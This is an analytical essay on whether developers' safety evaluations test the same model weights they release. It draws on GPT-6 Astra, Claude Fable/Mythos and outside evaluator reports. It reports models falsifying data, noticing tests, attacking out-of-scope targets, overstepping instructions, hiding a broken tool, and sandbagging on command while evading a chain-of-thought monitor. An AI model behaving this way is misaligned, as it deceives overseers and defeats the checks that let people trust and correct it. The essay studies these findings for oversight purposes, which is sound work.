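| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Release candidates and earlier snapshots | Yes, if one of the candidates became the release |
| Grok 4.20 (2026) | Final deployed checkpoint, unless otherwise specified | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast (2025) | "Near-final release checkpoint" | None reported |
| GPT-5 (2025) | The released version, in the final rounds | Yes, according to the Future of Life Institute |

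The defaults for Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.20 are the most exact wording here because they attach a version to every score. "Near-final" is much vaguer because it specifies neither a date nor an amount of training. The invented developer could call checkpoint A "near-final", though it was 42 days old at release.

Specific model labels in these reports can still be wrong. Two days after publishing its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The error was probably minor, though the products have different safeguards, which could change the scores on some tests.

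### Clues in the GPT-6 Astra report

OpenAI ran four biology tests on Astra for its High threshold, which concerns helping novices create known threats. Astra refused some of the questions, so these tests must have used a version that already had safety training. OpenAI published each score twice, once as measured and once with refusals counted as correct. The second score is a cautious upper limit.

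| Test | Alarm level | Score as measured | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra scores above the alarm level on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. Its measured score is well below that level, but its score with refusals counted as correct is above it. The test has 60 questions, and the gap between the two scores is equivalent to 16 refusals. Astra would also be above the alarm level if OpenAI had left the refusals out, since 38 correct answers out of 44 is 86%.

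The adjustment is sensible for a single version but can mislead readers who compare two. A model with more safety training refuses more questions, so its adjusted score rises even if it has learned nothing. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to this effect of safety training. In the invented release, version B's adjusted score could rise from 61% to 72% only because B refuses more often than A.

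A helpful-only version avoids this problem, and OpenAI used one to test for its Critical threshold, which concerns helping experts develop new threats. OpenAI gives scores for both versions on three of the four current tests.

| Test | Alarm level | Ordinary version | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
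| Co-evolution of a bacterial virus and its host (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |
| Packaging of a viral shell used in gene therapy | 0.600 | 0.528 | No separate score |

Removing the refusals made little difference. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the other, so the extra training doesn't seem to have damaged it much. This is close to the comparison Bowen and colleagues' definition calls for, although they had uncontroversial subjects in mind. OpenAI describes the helpful-only model as "new" but doesn't say which checkpoint it came from. If that checkpoint was several weeks older than the release, similar scores would show only that the refusals weren't hiding much capability, not what the last weeks of training had added.

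Some of the cybersecurity tests are easier to date. OpenAI built a benchmark from software vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 31.5% on it. OpenAI can't have run the full set before August, so the version it tested was in use no more than about five weeks before release. OpenAI also built two of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training. These check how the model behaves when something blocks it, and their results presumably describe the finished model or something very close to it.

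This evidence doesn't show whether the tested and released weights were identical. That matters little for cybersecurity, because Astra was already at Critical, OpenAI's highest level, and a later gain couldn't have raised it further. A later gain could matter more in biology, because Astra was only 0.072 below the alarm level on the viral shell test, and OpenAI doesn't state how much of that margin was meant to allow for changes after the test.

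OpenAI was more careful about which version of the software Astra attacked. In one expert-led test, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this near-final build lacked some of the security protections in the public release. Because that result wasn't enough to support the claim OpenAI wanted to make, the experts had Astra adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

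### Combining results from several snapshots

Anthropic drew on several snapshots for its decision on Mythos Preview. OpenAI also tests intermediate versions but publishes few of the results. A developer with scores from several versions must decide how to combine them into one judgment about the model it releases.

The simplest way to report results from several versions is to give the worst one. OpenAI did this in its summary of Astra's Critical-level biology scores, which gives whichever result is closest to the alarm level. The coronavirus and co-evolution scores come from the helpful-only version, and the protein score comes from the ordinary one. The summary is a reasonable estimate of the most that any tested version could do, but it doesn't describe any single version.

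Taking the worst result also slightly overstates a model's ability, because chance pushes some scores up. If four versions have the same true ability and each score has a typical error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which is an error in the safe direction. The larger problem is that the method covers only tested versions. If ability rises steadily during training, the untested final version may be more capable than any of them.

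A trend can help with that. Suppose the invented developer had also tested snapshots from 28 and 14 days before checkpoint A, which scored 52% and 57%. A scored 61%, so the model would have been gaining about 4.5 points every two weeks. At that rate, B would score about 72% after five more weeks of post-training, and the developer would have good reason to test B before releasing it. If the earlier snapshots had scored 60% and 61%, the same calculation would put B at about 62%.

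The forecast depends on the next five weeks of training resembling the last four. Developers often switch to a different kind of post-training near the end, so a flat trend in biology during weeks of training on coding may not last. A rising trend is therefore good evidence that a test is needed, but a flat trend is weaker evidence that it isn't.

Testing several snapshots can also expose faults in a test. In one OpenAI test, models had to pick the working protein from five similar candidates without knowing how many worked. Some interim checkpoints of Astra found the answer in the test's settings, where a label contained "single_true". The final version of Astra scored 0.0%, so a team that tested only that version might never have noticed the leak. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because of this.

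Reports would be easier to use if developers listed the tested snapshots in order, with scores for each. If a report says only that the results "informed" a decision, readers learn that several versions existed, but not whether the last one was better or worse than the others.

### Results borrowed from another version

Developers also rely on results from versions that they know to be different, and give reasons of very uneven strength.

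The best reason to apply one model's test results to another is that the two have identical weights. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos 5 and found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. It said Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. That seems right, because Fable 5's additional protections against misuse are unlikely to make the model more deceptive.

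The argument doesn't apply to every kind of result. For the next pair of models, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1. Because Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Fable, testing it is a cautious way to measure harmful answers, but it could understate Fable's unnecessary refusals. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but a harmless biology question might still set off one of Fable's classifiers.

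In 2025 OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for GPT-5 Pro, which used the same weights as the GPT-5 reasoning model but ran several lines of reasoning in parallel. Relying on the identical weights, OpenAI concluded that the safety results for the ordinary setting were a good guide to the Pro setting. This is plausible for refusals but doubtful for dangerous abilities, because people pay for parallel reasoning to get better answers to hard questions.

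On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", which are agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working in the background for long periods. It reran part of its test suite for the launch, including a test of how often the model fails to admit that its search tool is broken. Astra failed in 1.6% of cases at its highest reasoning setting and in 2.5% to 3.3% of cases when it worked to a time budget, as dots do. In a new test, OpenAI doubled the number of tasks between an agent's first and last assignment from five to ten, and the share of runs in which the agent moderately overstepped its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Testing Astra on single tasks would not have shown this increase, even with the final weights.

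OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, didn't need separate Critical-level tests because Luna scored lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level biology test. The EU Code's exemption for similarly safe models works in much the same way.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the High-level tests measure skill at fixing laboratory procedures, while the Critical-level tests measure skill at biological design. The GPT-6 results give some reason to doubt that a model's rank on one set carries over to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came closer to the alarm level on the co-evolution test than Astra did (11.35 against 12.58), although Astra is the more capable model overall. Skipping the tests was still probably safe, because none of the larger models reached a Critical-level alarm and Luna would have had to outperform all of them to reach one. OpenAI also stated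 what it had skipped and why, which is more than it did about the checkpoints for Astra.

### What outside evaluators received

Six outside organisations or groups of organisations tested Astra before its release. The table uses OpenAI's descriptions of the versions they had.

| Evaluator | Subject | Version | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | "Near-final, representative version" | Three days |
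| SecureBio | Biology | A pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two configurations with safeguards | Not stated |
| UK AI Security Institute | Alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model | Not stated | "Limited" for the monitoring tests |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in documents and web pages | "Safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | Not stated |
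| Four red-teaming companies | Jailbreaks | Access through a testing interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | Not stated |

The description of the version Apollo tested is the least exact of those that mention a version. The word "representative" implies that somebody compared that version with the planned release, but OpenAI doesn't describe the comparison. Apollo could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) on only two of the three days.

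Apollo's main result came from a simulated research task, in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and because, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought expressed suspicion of a test in 50.6% of samples.

Tests on a near-final version also call for caution because a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought can change during training. OpenAI measured this control in Astra, for example by telling it to leave out certain words. In chains of about a thousand tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI found that this ability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, a trend it had not seen in earlier models. An evaluator who reads an earlier checkpoint's reasoning may therefore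 see more candid reasoning than the released model would write. Nobody has published a comparison of the earlier and released versions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

SecureBio's results are easier to interpret because OpenAI matched most of them to a version. The virology scores came from the pre-release checkpoint, with refused questions left out. On a test of rebuilding published biological AI models, the helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the configurations with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. But OpenAI doesn't describe how the pre-release checkpoint differs from the release.

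A finding that a model can do something carries over to later versions better than a finding that it is safe, as the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. SecureBio reported that Astra was the first model it had tested that could design plausible proteins within SecureBio's limits on time and computing power. Another few weeks of training are unlikely to have removed that skill.

Behaviour changes more easily, and different instructions can be enough to change it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises that seemed to give it internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so the institute wasn't sure how the model would behave on a real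 network.

The institute also didn't have time to finish testing whether Astra can evade monitoring while it works as an agent. Up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing during long simulated cyberattacks, and the institute could say only that this would be a problem if it continued after release. It measured abilities that might help Astra evade a monitor but made no claim about whether the model would succeed.

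SecureBio's later work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of outside testing that kept pace with changes to the model. SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings four days after getting access, including a low refusal rate that OpenAI then corrected. On 6 November it received updated versions that OpenAI expected to launch. It delivered its final report a week later, on 13 November, four days before the release.

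SecureBio had initially expected better refusals. Earlier pre-release checkpoints, including one of GPT-6 Astra, had refused this kind of request even with the classifiers off. The previous model's results, or a report based only on SecureBio's first week, would have given the wrong answer for the new model. SecureBio's final results are much stronger evidence about the released model, although OpenAI could still have changed the model between 6 and 17 November.

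Outside reviews of whole risk reports have a longer delay. For example, readers can't learn much about the specific abilities of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, because both models came out almost four months after the date the review covers.

### What an outsider can check

An ordinary user can check some claims about refusals by sending similar requests to the released model. Claims about dangerous abilities are much harder to check because safeguards block many of the requests a tester would make. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that demonstrates a security flaw) with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders. An outsider who got a low score when testing the public product would therefore learn almost nothing about whether OpenAI's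 published capability scores were right.

Many of the tests are also private. The three newest Critical-level biology tests use unpublished experimental data, so outsiders can't rerun them on the released model and have to take the scores on trust. OpenAI has a good reason to keep tests private, because a model may have already seen the answers to public ones. On one public benchmark, Astra couldn't exploit the vulnerability it had been given, so it used a different one that it recalled from its training. OpenAI thinks Astra's perfect score on that benchmark may be inflated as a result.

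Readers can at least compare results when two organisations publish them for the same test. OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra on what appear to be the same virology questions. OpenAI reported a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct, which implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding refusals, as SecureBio does, raises OpenAI's 55.8% to about 60.2%. SecureBio reported 57.8% for the pre-release checkpoint it tested.

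The 2.4-point difference could come from different checkpoints, different prompts or chance. It is small enough to suggest that neither party made a serious mistake, but it doesn't show whether they had the same weights. Readers could check this if each score were published with a fingerprint of the weights behind it.

Comparisons with earlier models have the same problem. OpenAI warns that its scores for already launched models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. OpenAI can also change the test. In the original card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs, and after OpenAI updated the test on 22 September, the figure was 7.3%. To compare Astra's capabilities or behavior with its predecessor's, a reader has to work out which version of the predecessor and which version of the test each score refers to.

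OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which scores mattered to the decision. An exact version label would be most useful for those scores.

Readers may still miss such a label when a developer provides one. In his long review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he tries to skip whatever looks exactly as expected. That is sensible with a long document, but a sentence about which checkpoint the testers used looks routine even when it changes what the results mean.

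The Future of Life Institute's indicator is valuable because it specifically covers whether a company reports testing its release version. However, it presumably depends on what companies disclose, and an outside index can record such a report but cannot confirm it. Confirmation would require access to the weights or to the company's test records. The EU's AI Office can now demand both, and an auditor or embedded evaluator could have them if the company agreed.

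Testing the right weights doesn't guarantee a true score either. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought detected less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol was detected nearly every time. OpenAI has not reported Astra underperforming without being told to, but it concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did try to hide its abilities. The 16-point drop is nearly twice the invented developer's margin, and it could occur on the final weights as easily as on a checkpoint from six weeks before.
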